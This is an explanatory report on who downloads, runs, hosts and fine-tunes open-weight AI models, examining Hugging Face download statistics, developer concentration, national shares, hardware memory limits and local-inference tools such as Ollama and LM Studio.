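# Who runs and modifies open-weight AI models in practice

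## What open-weight models are and how people come to use them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that the model learned in training. In a language model, they determine what text the model produces from a given input. Companies that sell closed models, such as OpenAI with its flagship GPT models and Anthropic with Claude, keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that open-weight models range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters and that some of their licences restrict commercial use.

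Much of the public argument about open-weight models rests on assumptions about who uses them. Supporters of open release expect it to democratize AI, while critics worry that it gives capable tools to people who will misuse them, beyond the reach of any oversight. This report examines how many people run the models, what kinds of people they are, who modifies the models, and what the answers imply for claims about democratization, misuse and oversight. Exact answers are hard to get because developers who publish weights receive no record of what people then do with them.

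### Running and changing a model

Weights need software to run them. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, describes a model as an architecture (the arrangement of the calculations), the parameters (which include the weights), and the code that carries out the calculations. To run a language model, a program loads the parameters into memory and splits the input into tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. It then calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, all without needing an internet connection.

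Running a model takes memory, which largely determines who can run which models. The size of the weights in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes about 16 gigabytes, plus some memory for the text being processed. At 4 bits it takes about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits in less memory. This makes the parameters less precise and usually lowers the model's quality a little.

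Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, or a hobbyist might fine-tune one on fiction. Fine-tuning usually takes far less data and computing than training a model from scratch.

An adapter is a small file of trained parameters that changes how a model behaves without altering the model's original parameters. People can share the adapter alone, and anyone who has the original model can attach it.

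People also merge models, combining the parameters of two or more into one. In all these cases, the model they start from is called the base model, and an uploaded result that names its base is called a derivative.

### Open weights and open source

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires much more than published weights, although people often use "open source" and "open weight" as synonyms. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get the parts that are public or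 for sale.

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI does not require developers to release all their training data. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the law often forbids sharing medical records and other sensitive material, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Schneier rejects this compromise in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, arguing that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. The Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its training data. The Initiative seems right about modification, since fine-tuning starts from the weights. Schneier's objection is stronger for auditing, because outsiders who lack the data cannot check what a model learned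 from.

Few prominent releases meet even the Initiative's standard. When its volunteers tested the definition, the models that passed included Pythia, OLMo and T5, which are known mainly to researchers. Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe that the definition requires. Almost everything that people download and run as open-source AI is therefore open-weight only. They can use and change it, but they have to trust whatever the developer says about how it was made.

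### How far open models trail closed ones

Whether people choose an open model depends partly on how good it is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. Raschka took each open model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the actual gap could be larger.

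The size of the gap also depends on the test. In May, Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the same group in October, reported a longer lag for cybersecurity skills alone. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from spring 2026, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. This may be because open developers tune their models more closely to the well-known tests, in which case headline scores overstate what those models can do.

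A lag of a few months matters little for routine work. "Most agent work isn't hard," one software founder told Gillin, and companies have often chosen open models for such work to save money. That motive may be weakening. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identifies the strongest model at each price. An open-weight model was strongest at 41% of price points in June, but at only 3% by late October. Village sells data and built the measure itself. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, reported a more favorable comparison in September, with the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. If Village's figure holds up, the people with the strongest reasons to choose open weights are those who want to keep their data in the building, alter the model freely, or run it offline, which a closed service cannot offer them.

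### From developer to end user

Several other parties may stand between the developer of an open-weight model and the person who reads its output. Those who could be called "users" differ at each step, and so do the parties that can see them.

| Step | Who could be called the user | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Download | The person or machine that fetches the files | The download site, and the developer in part |
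| Repackaging | The repackager, and whoever downloads the new copy | The download site, and the repackager in part |
| Local run | The person at the computer | As a rule, nobody else |
| Self-hosted server | The organisation, and the staff or customers it serves | The organisation |
| Hosted service | The customer who sends requests | The host, and any gateway in between |
| Application | The company that builds it, and its end users | The company sees its end users; the host sees mainly the company |

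Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, went through most of these steps within two months. Moonshot released it on January 27, 2026, on the Hub, which is run by the company Hugging Face and is the main public place for sharing open-weight models. It has 1 trillion parameters, according to the documentation of SGLang, a program for running models on servers. Software running the model uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, which reduces computation, but it normally has to keep all of them in memory.

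Six days later the chipmaker NVIDIA uploaded a quantized copy, *Kimi K2.5 NVFP4* (2026), which carries a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model. This made NVIDIA a repackager, a party that converts or compresses other people's models and uploads them again for easier use. Downloads of such a copy count towards the repackager's page, not the developer's. The Hub can still link the two pages if the uploader names the base model in a form field, as Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains. Another account duplicated the whole Kimi K2.5 repository, including Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5 Deployment Guide*, under the name "Open", and a note in the file history records where it came from.

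Few people could run this model locally (on their own computer or phone), because even at 4 bits per parameter its weights would fill about 500 gigabytes of memory. People who run models locally mostly use much smaller ones, often in quantized versions, which Hugging Face encourages developers to upload for people with limited computing power.

An organisation with servers has more choice. It can self-host, which means running the model on machines that it owns or rents and controls itself. An example for the serving program SGLang runs Kimi K2.5 across eight NVIDIA H200 processors in one machine. vLLM's *Kimi K2.5*, a recipe for a rival program, runs NVIDIA's smaller copy of the model across four newer processors. Thousands of employees at a hospital or bank might use the model on such a server, and no outsider's figures would include them.

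People who do not want to manage servers can send their requests to a company that runs the model for them, which is called hosted use. Open weights allow any number of companies to compete to host the same model, and their versions may differ. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K2.5* (2026), the host Featherless lists an 8-bit version limited to 32,768 tokens of text at a time, although the model can handle about 256,000. Customers may also use a gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models and hosts and can count the traffic.

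The last step is an application. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, launched a programming model called Composer 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection consisting mostly of code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to improve its programming. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Cursor did not mention Kimi at the launch and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to it. A Cursor executive said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final product. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI, under an authorized commercial partnership.

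Fireworks ran Kimi K2.5, and Cursor was the customer. The investor Tunguz put the audience for the launch at more than a million daily Cursor users, most of whom probably didn't know that a Chinese open-weight model was underneath. The model therefore had either one user or more than a million, depending on whether one counts Cursor or the people who use it. The arrangement may not last. By the time of the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor was training new models from scratch, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports.

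### Why no census exists

Downloading a model copies its files, and running the copy sends nothing back to the developer. The developer therefore has data only on downloads, and that data is imprecise. Hugging Face counts requests to its own servers for certain files, usually a small configuration file, and its *Models Download Stats* says that users' machines report nothing. Organisations on a paid plan can export daily totals for their models, but Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns that these count one person's repeated downloads separately. For a further fee, Hugging Face supplies a log of individual requests, each with a scrambled identifier for the account or internet address and the country and region. Moonshot could use such a log to estimate how many accounts and addresses downloaded Kimi K2.5, and from where, but could not learn from it whether anyone ran the model or for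 what purpose.

Some developers collect more by "gating" a model, which, according to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, means people must share their username and email address with the developer before they can download it. Meta has gated its Llama models, and its *Hugging Face* page lists the steps for applicants, who fill in their details, accept the licence and wait for a review that can take a few days. The developer gets a list of names, but a person on the list may never open the files, or may run them for a thousand colleagues. Employers do not necessarily know more. The download report that Hugging Face offers to organisations shows how much data each member downloaded and when they last did so, but not which models they downloaded.

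A little information about how people run these models reaches software developers, hosts and gateways. The serving program vLLM sends its maintainers anonymous data on hardware and configuration by default, according to vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection*. It repeats the report every ten minutes, and operators can switch it off. A fine-tuning library from Hugging Face sends one anonymous signal each time someone sets up a training run, according to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*. Hosts and gateways have much better records because every request passes through their systems, but each has records only for its own customers.

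Hugging Face has the broadest single view of open-model use. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), said it had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 200,000 companies. People and companies use the site for many purposes, including sharing datasets, so these figures don't set a clear upper or lower limit on how many run models. Huang gave them while announcing that NVIDIA would buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). NVIDIA would then own the most important source of open-model download counts, while also selling the chips that run the models and, by Huang's account, contributing more open models and data to Hugging Face than anyone else.

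Adding the partial counts together would not give the total number of users, because some people would be counted more than once and others would be missed. A programmer who downloads a model, tries another through a gateway and works in Cursor could appear in three of the counts. None of them includes someone who runs a file copied from a friend's disk.

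## What download counts show about users

Most claims about the popularity of open-weight models rest on the Hub's download counts, which are public and exceed 100 million for a few models. The Hub counts requests to its servers, and one person can cause thousands of requests or none, so the counts don't show how many people use a model.

### How the Hub counts a download

A model on the Hub is a folder of files, called a repository. Developers split large models into pieces and often publish several formats, so if the Hub counted every file, one person fetching one model could add dozens of downloads. Hugging Face therefore counts only requests for certain "query files", by default config.json, which describes the model's architecture. It counts a different file for some software libraries, and any developer can propose a rule for a new library.

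The Hub counts two kinds of web request, GET and HEAD, as downloads. A GET request fetches the file, while a HEAD request fetches only information about it, such as its size or version. Programs that already have a copy of a model often send a HEAD request to check that the copy is still current, and the Hub counts a download even though none of the file's content is transferred.

Some exceptions inflate the count. People who run models locally often use GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file, and a repository may offer ten GGUF files of the same model at different levels of quantization. The Hub counts each file, so copying the whole repository adds ten downloads. Other downloads go uncounted. In a forum thread, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer reported that people were fetching a model through a direct link and through Hugging Face's own Python library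 without adding to its total. The developer then uploaded a configuration file that had nothing to do with the model, and the Hub counted requests for that file.

Hugging Face's download counts for datasets come closer to counting people. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all the files that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes count as one download. The public counts for models don't group files this way.

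### What separates a download from a person

A software company might test its product automatically after every code change, with each test starting on a clean machine and downloading a tiny model to check that the product can load one. At 50 tests a day, this adds more than 18,000 downloads a year, although nobody reads the model's output. If a bank downloads a large model once, copies it to its own servers and offers it to 8,000 employees, the Hub may record only one download.

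Automated tests can raise a model's download count even when few people use the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the serving program vLLM, whose automated tests download OPT-125M, a small language model from 2022 that hardly anyone still uses. Download counts can also understate use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) notes that cloud companies may keep their own copies of popular models and serve customers from those. The Hub's counts also miss downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

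Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million downloads by May 23, 2026, less than four months after its release, according to Lambert and Brand. The model needs far too much memory for an ordinary computer, so the number of people and organisations that could run it must be much smaller. Automated tests, version checks and servers that reload the model probably account for most of the downloads.

The all-time totals can also fall. In June 2026 a programmer who had been recording the Hub's counts every day reported the problem in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. Over five days, the all-time count fell by 8.6%, or 1.7 million downloads, for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, by 3.6% for a larger model in the same series, and by 10.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A Hugging Face employee replied that the team knew about the issue and was working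 on it, but did not say whether the earlier or the later figures were wrong. When the total falls from one day to the next, subtracting the two to estimate daily downloads gives a negative number.

### Five years of download records

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal records, and four of the nine authors work there. They used this access to remove some of the noise that outsiders cannot, by counting at most one download per user, per model, per day. The testing company above would fall from 50 downloads a day to one, if its machines count as one user, and the bank would stay at one in total. After a year, the company would still have 365 times the bank's count.

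They also dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the Hub, and these had 97.6% of all downloads. The records run from June 2020 to August 2025 and contain 2.2 billion downloads.

Even after this cleaning, models from before 2023 had a disproportionate number of downloads, which the researchers attribute to outdated software that keeps loading them automatically. Their main analysis therefore counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, a cutoff they defend by arguing that better or more efficient versions usually appear within a year. The filter makes sense for tracking which new models people choose, but it is less suitable for measuring total use because it excludes, for example, a company that has run the same document-search model since 2022.

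No model released in 2026 ranked among the 25 most downloaded in Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), though older models have had longer to collect downloads.

A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeats the analysis with no limit on model age and with a limit of six months. The main trends held up under the six-month limit, but without any limit, old text and image models took up much more of the total. The later version also notes that the records exclude models that their owners have since deleted, renamed or made private. It changes the first version's description of a shift in "economic power" to a shift in "usage share", and warns against treating downloads as a measure of deployment or revenue. Many downloads lead to no use at all, so even "usage share" overstates what the counts show.

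### Concentration among developers

To measure how far a few developers dominate, Longpre and colleagues used two standard measures from economics. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here n is the number of developers, and each s is one developer's share of downloads as a fraction. H is 1 if one developer has all the downloads and 1/n if every developer has the same number.

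The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole group. With the developers ranked from the smallest share to the largest, it is:

G = 2(1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + n·sₙ)/n − (n + 1)/n

G equals 0 if all shares are the same and approaches 1 as one developer among many takes everything.

Suppose four developers have 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of downloads. Then H = 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.30. The sum inside the Gini formula is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 1.6 = 3.0, so G = 6/4 − 5/4 = 0.25. If four more developers upload models that nobody downloads, H stays at 0.30 but G rises to 0.625. Most models on the Hub have very few downloads, so the Gini coefficient tends to be high there however downloads are split among the leading developers. H is therefore the better measure of whether a few developers dominate.

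Both measures fell for several years and then began to rise again in 2025. In 2021 the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was between about 0.3 and 0.6, depending on whether the researchers calculated it for developers or countries. Three equal competitors would produce an index of roughly 0.3. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads at the time.

Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, led hobbyists and online groups to start uploading adapters for particular artistic styles. The share held by developers outside the top 20 grew from about 20% to more than 50%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family later became popular, and together they accounted for 14% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025.

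Those records stop in August 2025, but Qwen's lead kept growing, at least among language models. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million downloads of Qwen models in February 2026, compared with 71.2 million for eight other leading developers combined. Alibaba released a new series that month, which may have exaggerated the gap, but Qwen was also ahead in December, when it had 87.5 million downloads and a similar group of developers had 61.3 million.

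Hugging Face's summer report found that 1.5% of repositories across the whole Hub had 99.2% of downloads, and that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). The second figure implies that about 426,000 of the Hub's 2.96 million models had reached 200 downloads. That is hard to reconcile with the work of Longpre and colleagues, who had found twice as many a year earlier, using a stricter way of counting. Deleted models could explain part of the difference, but the two analyses probably defined a download differently.

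In its spring report, published in March, Hugging Face (2026) states that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. It cites research by Longpre and colleagues but appears to have misdescribed their figure, which is the combined share of the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one week over five years. Downloads are certainly very concentrated, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

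### Why small models dominate

According to Wallstreetcn's account of the summer report, models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, and models with over 100 billion account for 1%. Many of the small models don't write text, so the 83% figure doesn't mean that most people who use open-weight models are talking to very small chatbots.

Many of the most downloaded models are encoders, which turn a passage of text or an image into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search tool can find relevant documents even when they share no words with the query. Others are classifiers, which assign labels such as "spam" or "complaint". BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, shares first place in the all-time ranking by Longpre and colleagues, even with their one-year age limit. The standard version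 has only about 110 million parameters.

Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to record what the 2,875 most popular models do. Models that encode text or images accounted for about half of their downloads, text generators for 22% and image generators for 19%. Hugging Face's spring report likewise describes models with hundreds of millions of parameters as tools for search, tagging and document processing. People who search a shop's website may be using such a model without knowing it.

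Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 models that generate text, leaving out encoders and image generators. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were the largest group, with 33.8% of downloads, and all models under 10 billion together accounted for about 75%. The typical downloaded language model is therefore several times larger than the typical downloaded model overall, though still small compared with the best open models.

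Automated downloads probably favour small models even within this group. By Lambert and Brand's estimate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely collects 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, partly because it is cheaper to run and partly because programmers prefer to load something small in tests. To compare models more fairly, they devised the Relative Adoption Metric:

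RAM = D / C₁₀

A model's score is its total downloads a given number of days after release, divided by the tenth-highest total that models of similar size had reached at the same age. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than that tenth-place total. Kimi K2.5 scored 1.64 after a week and 9.55 after 90 days, so it was a late success among very large models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in 2025, still scored about 20 after six months. The metric removes much of the advantage that small models have, but it can't distinguish downloads by people from downloads by test systems.

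Average model sizes also need careful interpretation. Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few giant models can produce such a gap. If 99 people download a model with 0.4 billion parameters and one downloads a model with 1,000 billion, the mean is about 10 billion and the median is 0.4 billion.

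The researchers interpret the gap as growing inequality between "power users" with expensive hardware and typical developers without it. They may be right, but software that automatically fetches small models also lowers the median, so the median may be a poor measure of what a typical person can run.

### Why China's share is 17%, 41% or 56%

Three figures for China's share of downloads vary widely, though they come from almost the same source, the Hub's records. They differ mainly in which downloads they include.

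| Source | Models counted | Period | Downloads with no clear country | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All types, under a year old | August 2024 to August 2025 | Included in the total | 17.1% |
| Hugging Face, spring report | Models on the Hub | February 2025 to February 2026 | Probably left out | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 text-generating models | November 2023 to March 2026 | Left out | 56% |

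Longpre and colleagues assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters. They did not guess where individuals live, so the 33.8% of downloads that went to models from unaffiliated users are not assigned to a country. A further 23.8% went to models from international or online groups. Without these two categories, China's share rises from 17% to 40% and that of the United States from 16% to 37%.

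These adjusted shares are very close to those in Hugging Face's spring report, which gives China 41%. *China is winning the open source AI race*, from daily.dev, puts the American share at 36.5% over the same twelve months. The spring report also attributes about half of all downloads over four years to models without a clear home country. Including those models in the total would leave little room for the two countries' combined 77.5%, so Hugging Face most likely left them out.

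Repackaging lowers the 17% figure further, so the figure understates how many of the downloaded models were originally Chinese. Longpre and colleagues' ranking credits each repackaged copy to its uploader, although they traced copies back to the original developer for some of their other charts.

Lambert and Brand get a higher Chinese share because they count only text generators from the United States, China and Europe. This leaves out the older encoders, many of them American, that are still heavily downloaded. By March 2026 they attributed 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads (56%) to Chinese models, 723 million to American ones and 163 million to European ones. Elsewhere they put the total for their tracked models at over 3 billion, which would put the Chinese share below 40%.

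They removed suspicious spikes from data up to July 2025 but not from later data, so some of the sixfold increase in downloads between March 2025 and March 2026 may come from the looser filtering. They also run a project that campaigns for more investment in American open models, and a large Chinese lead helps their case. But Longpre and colleagues and Hugging Face, who have no such campaign, also put China ahead of the United States in their most recent data. China's lead is therefore fairly certain, though its size depends on what one counts.

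### What is known about the downloaders

These shares are based on where developers have their headquarters, so they don't measure how many people in China use open-weight models. A download counted as "Chinese" may come from a student in Ohio or a server in Frankfurt. Nearly all published download figures have the same limit, because they count downloads by developer and include very little information about the people or machines that downloaded the models.

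Hugging Face has better information in its request logs, which it sells to publishers. Besides locations, the logs show the type of each request and the name of the software that sent it. Hugging Face leaves HEAD requests and partial downloads in the logs so that publishers can filter them out themselves. A publisher could use this data to separate many of the test systems from people using a web browser. But each publisher can buy logs only for its own models, so outsiders can't use them to study downloaders in general.

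Hugging Face's spring report states that models and datasets are typically used most in the regions where they are made, and suggests that developers prefer models that suit their language and technical needs. This is plausible, but internet addresses show where machines are, which may not be where their users are. A German company that rents servers in Virginia would look American. The Hub's data also exclude downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese platform, so they probably understate use in China.

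Downloads have also grown much faster than the site's user base. Hugging Face reports that its registered users nearly doubled during 2025, to 13 million, while the downloads that Lambert and Brand track grew sixfold over roughly the same period. The comparison is rough, because people can download most models without an account and the looser filtering exaggerates the growth. Even so, much of the increase probably came from existing users and their machines.

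AI agents may widen this gap. According to the AI Wire, the summer report noted that coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, were becoming a direct source of traffic to the Hub. Their share of the traffic is unclear. An agent asked to build a search tool might download several models to compare them, and the person who asked may never learn the models' names.

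"Likes" on the Hub come closer to counting people, because each account can like a model only once. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), Hugging Face's fall report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), found that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest rise in the Hub's history, and nearly 19,000 in less than three months. Likes still greatly undercount users, because most people who use a model never click the button. Download counts are probably far too high for most popular models. Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller Alibaba model, still had 18 million downloads after its total shrank in June.

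## Who runs models on their own computers

Data on the hardware people own, figures published by toolmakers, surveys of programmers and scans of the internet are better evidence of who runs models at home than download counts, which show little about these users. Most of the better evidence is about programmers.

Running a model locally means running it on one's own computer or phone. This differs from self-hosting by an organisation, even when both use the same software, and from using an application, such as Cursor, that sends requests to a hosted model. *The state of open source AI models in 2025* (Clyburn, 2026) also separates hobbyists with their own hardware from organisations that need models on their premises.

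The most popular tools for running models locally now also offer hosted models. In July 2026 LM Studio (2026), which makes a desktop program for running models, introduced Bionic, an app that lets people switch between a model on their own machine and a larger one in the company's cloud. Its competitor Ollama also has a cloud service. Someone may therefore use one of these tools every day without running a model on their own computer.

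### How much memory a model needs

With working memory added to the size of the weights, the total that a model needs is approximately:

M = P × b / 8 + W

A computer needs enough memory to hold a model's weights, plus working memory for the text being processed. The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the number of bits that store each one, divided by 8. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take 4 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, 13.5 gigabytes for one with 27 billion, and about 1,390 gigabytes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has about 2.78 trillion.

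Actual files are somewhat larger because the common "4-bit" formats keep some parameters at higher precision and also store the scaling factors that software needs to decode the rest. In Ollama's list of models, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters is 17 gigabytes, and DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion is 404 gigabytes, where the formula gives 336. Both files use about 5 bits per parameter.

| Parameters | Weights at exactly 4 bits | Weights at about 5 bits | What could hold them |
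|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 5 GB | An 8 GB graphics card or an ordinary laptop |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 17 GB | A 24 GB graphics card or a well-equipped laptop |
| 2.78 trillion | 1,390 GB | 1,740 GB | A group of servers, or more than 40 of the largest gaming cards |

The working memory a model needs grows with the length of the text, because the software stores numbers for every token so far to avoid recalculating them for each new one. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it stores 65,536 numbers per token, which take up about 0.13 megabytes at 16 bits each. A conversation of 8,000 tokens adds about 1 gigabyte, and one that fills the model's limit of 128,000 tokens adds about 17 gigabytes, several times the size of the compressed model. Someone with an 8-gigabyte card can chat with this model comfortably but can't give it a whole book.

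A model that is too big for the graphics card may still run, though much more slowly, because programs such as LM Studio can keep part of it in the computer's main memory. Recent Apple computers share one pool of memory between the processor and the graphics chip, so a laptop can hold models that would otherwise need an expensive card. The programmer Willison (2026), who tests new models on a MacBook Pro, calls 27 billion parameters "an excellent size" for a reasonably well-equipped laptop.

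### What people's computers can hold

The best public data on home hardware comes from a monthly survey by Valve, which owns Steam, the largest shop for PC games. The survey is opt-in, and Valve publishes percentages but not the number of machines, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). In July 2026, graphics cards with 16 gigabytes of memory became the most common, at 25.9% of systems, just ahead of 8-gigabyte cards at 25.3%, according to PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* (2026). The 16-gigabyte share had risen by 1.4 percentage points in a month, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

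Some of that rise may come from changes in how Valve counts. Valve admitted in February that it had misreported the memory of some graphics cards (NewMaxx, 2026, *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings*). HotHardware suspects a quirk in the July figures too, since older and cheaper cards still lead the ranking of individual models. The most common, NVIDIA's RTX 3060, has 12 gigabytes and a share of only 3.88%. The memory figures also combine separate graphics cards with graphics chips built into the processor, which use main memory. TweakTown reports that most Steam users still have less than 16 gigabytes of graphics memory.

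A typical gaming PC can run a model with 8 to 14 billion parameters entirely on its graphics card. The 17-gigabyte file for Gemma 3 27B is slightly too large for the most common card memory size. People who play PC games probably have better graphics hardware than the general public, so a smaller share of all computers can likely run an 8 to 14 billion parameter model well.

### How good the models that fit are

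A gaming card can run models about as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI. Epoch compared the leading models with those that fit on one RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, which then cost under $2,500. It used two sets of exam questions, a combined index of several tests and a ranking based on users' votes. For example, a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters, released in late July 2025, scored 53 on the combined index. OpenAI's o1, released almost eight months earlier, scored 52.

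Epoch warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The data also ends in August 2025. Since then the best open models have become far too large for a home computer, so their four-month average lag doesn't apply to people running models at home. In September 2026 Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the overall leader on an index of this kind, while the best that runs on one server scored 10 points below.

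Enthusiasts expect the gap to close slowly. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that a model running on one RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory, will match GLM 5.2, a large Chinese open model, in roughly 18 months. That is slower than Epoch's estimate suggests, even though GLM 5.2 is not the best model available.

Most gamers' graphics cards have at most half the memory of an RTX 5090, and the models that fit on them are weaker still. A hosted chatbot is usually the better option for someone who cares only about quality, so many of those who run models locally must have some other reason, such as privacy or enjoyment.

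### The main tools and their user numbers

The local-model movement began with llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov wrote in an evening in March 2023. Meta's original Llama software required NVIDIA hardware, while llama.cpp worked on a much wider range of machines (Willison, 2026). Willison used it to run a 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop one night and a 13-billion-parameter model the next morning. The project moved to Hugging Face in February 2026. Its users are hard to count because other programs, including Ollama, contain it.

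Ollama downloads and starts a model with a single command. The company claims 8.9 million developers a month, double the January figure, according to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* (July 2026). It also reports nearly a million installs a week.

The company announced these numbers along with new funding, and neither The Next Web nor SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (2026) explains how the company identifies a "developer". The monthly total grew by about 4.5 million in half a year, an average of roughly 170,000 a week. If there were close to a million installs a week, most of them added no lasting user. They may have been reinstalls, second computers, automated tests or people who tried a model once and gave up.

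The 8.9 million also includes an unknown number of people who use only Ollama's cloud, where the company says token volume has more than doubled each month. But one installation can serve many people. SiliconANGLE notes that developers often use Ollama behind other programs, such as Open WebUI, which gives a group its own private ChatGPT-style site.

LM Studio has a graphical interface for finding models and chatting with them. According to Real Python, it can also run in the background on a machine with no screen and serve models to the owner's other devices. LM Studio's announcement of Bionic doesn't include a user count. Other tools include Jan, an open-source desktop chat program, and MLX, Apple's software for its own chips.

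Downloads offer a rough check on how popular these tools are. Qwen models in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and LM Studio use, were downloaded about 39.6 million times a month, according to Wallstreetcn's account of Hugging Face's summer 2026 report. That was nearly twice the number for Gemma and more than five times the number for Llama. The number of repositories tagged for GGUF grew by 464% in seven months, while the total number of repositories grew by 21.5%. These download counts have the same problems as other Hub download counts, and they omit models fetched from Ollama's own library. Repackagers, who make most GGUF files, may also have produced much of the growth in repositories without matching growth in users.

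Phones and web browsers can also run small models. The two smallest Gemma 3 models in Ollama's list are 815 megabytes and 3.3 gigabytes, so both can fit on a recent phone. Software libraries such as WebLLM and Transformers.js run models inside a browser tab, with no separate program to install. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, even without a signal. These farmers run a model locally but would not appear in Ollama's figures or in a survey of programmers.

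### What developers report

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys its users every year. Its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) included a question only for people who used or built AI agents, and 51.1% of those who answered had used Ollama in the past year. The 3,758 people who answered made up 7.7% of the full sample, so the result doesn't show how many developers overall use Ollama.

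About 1,920 of the roughly 49,000 survey participants, or 3.9%, reported using Ollama. This is a minimum for the share who run models locally, because people who don't work with agents may also do so, and others may use a different tool. It includes anyone who tried Ollama once during the year.

The survey also gives indirect evidence about motives. Among 28,930 respondents, 81% had concerns about the security and privacy of their data when using agents, and 53% agreed that the cost of some agent platforms was a barrier. Running a model locally keeps the data on the machine and avoids charges per token, though the owner still pays for hardware and electricity. The questions were about agents in general, so they don't show how many people chose a local model for either reason.

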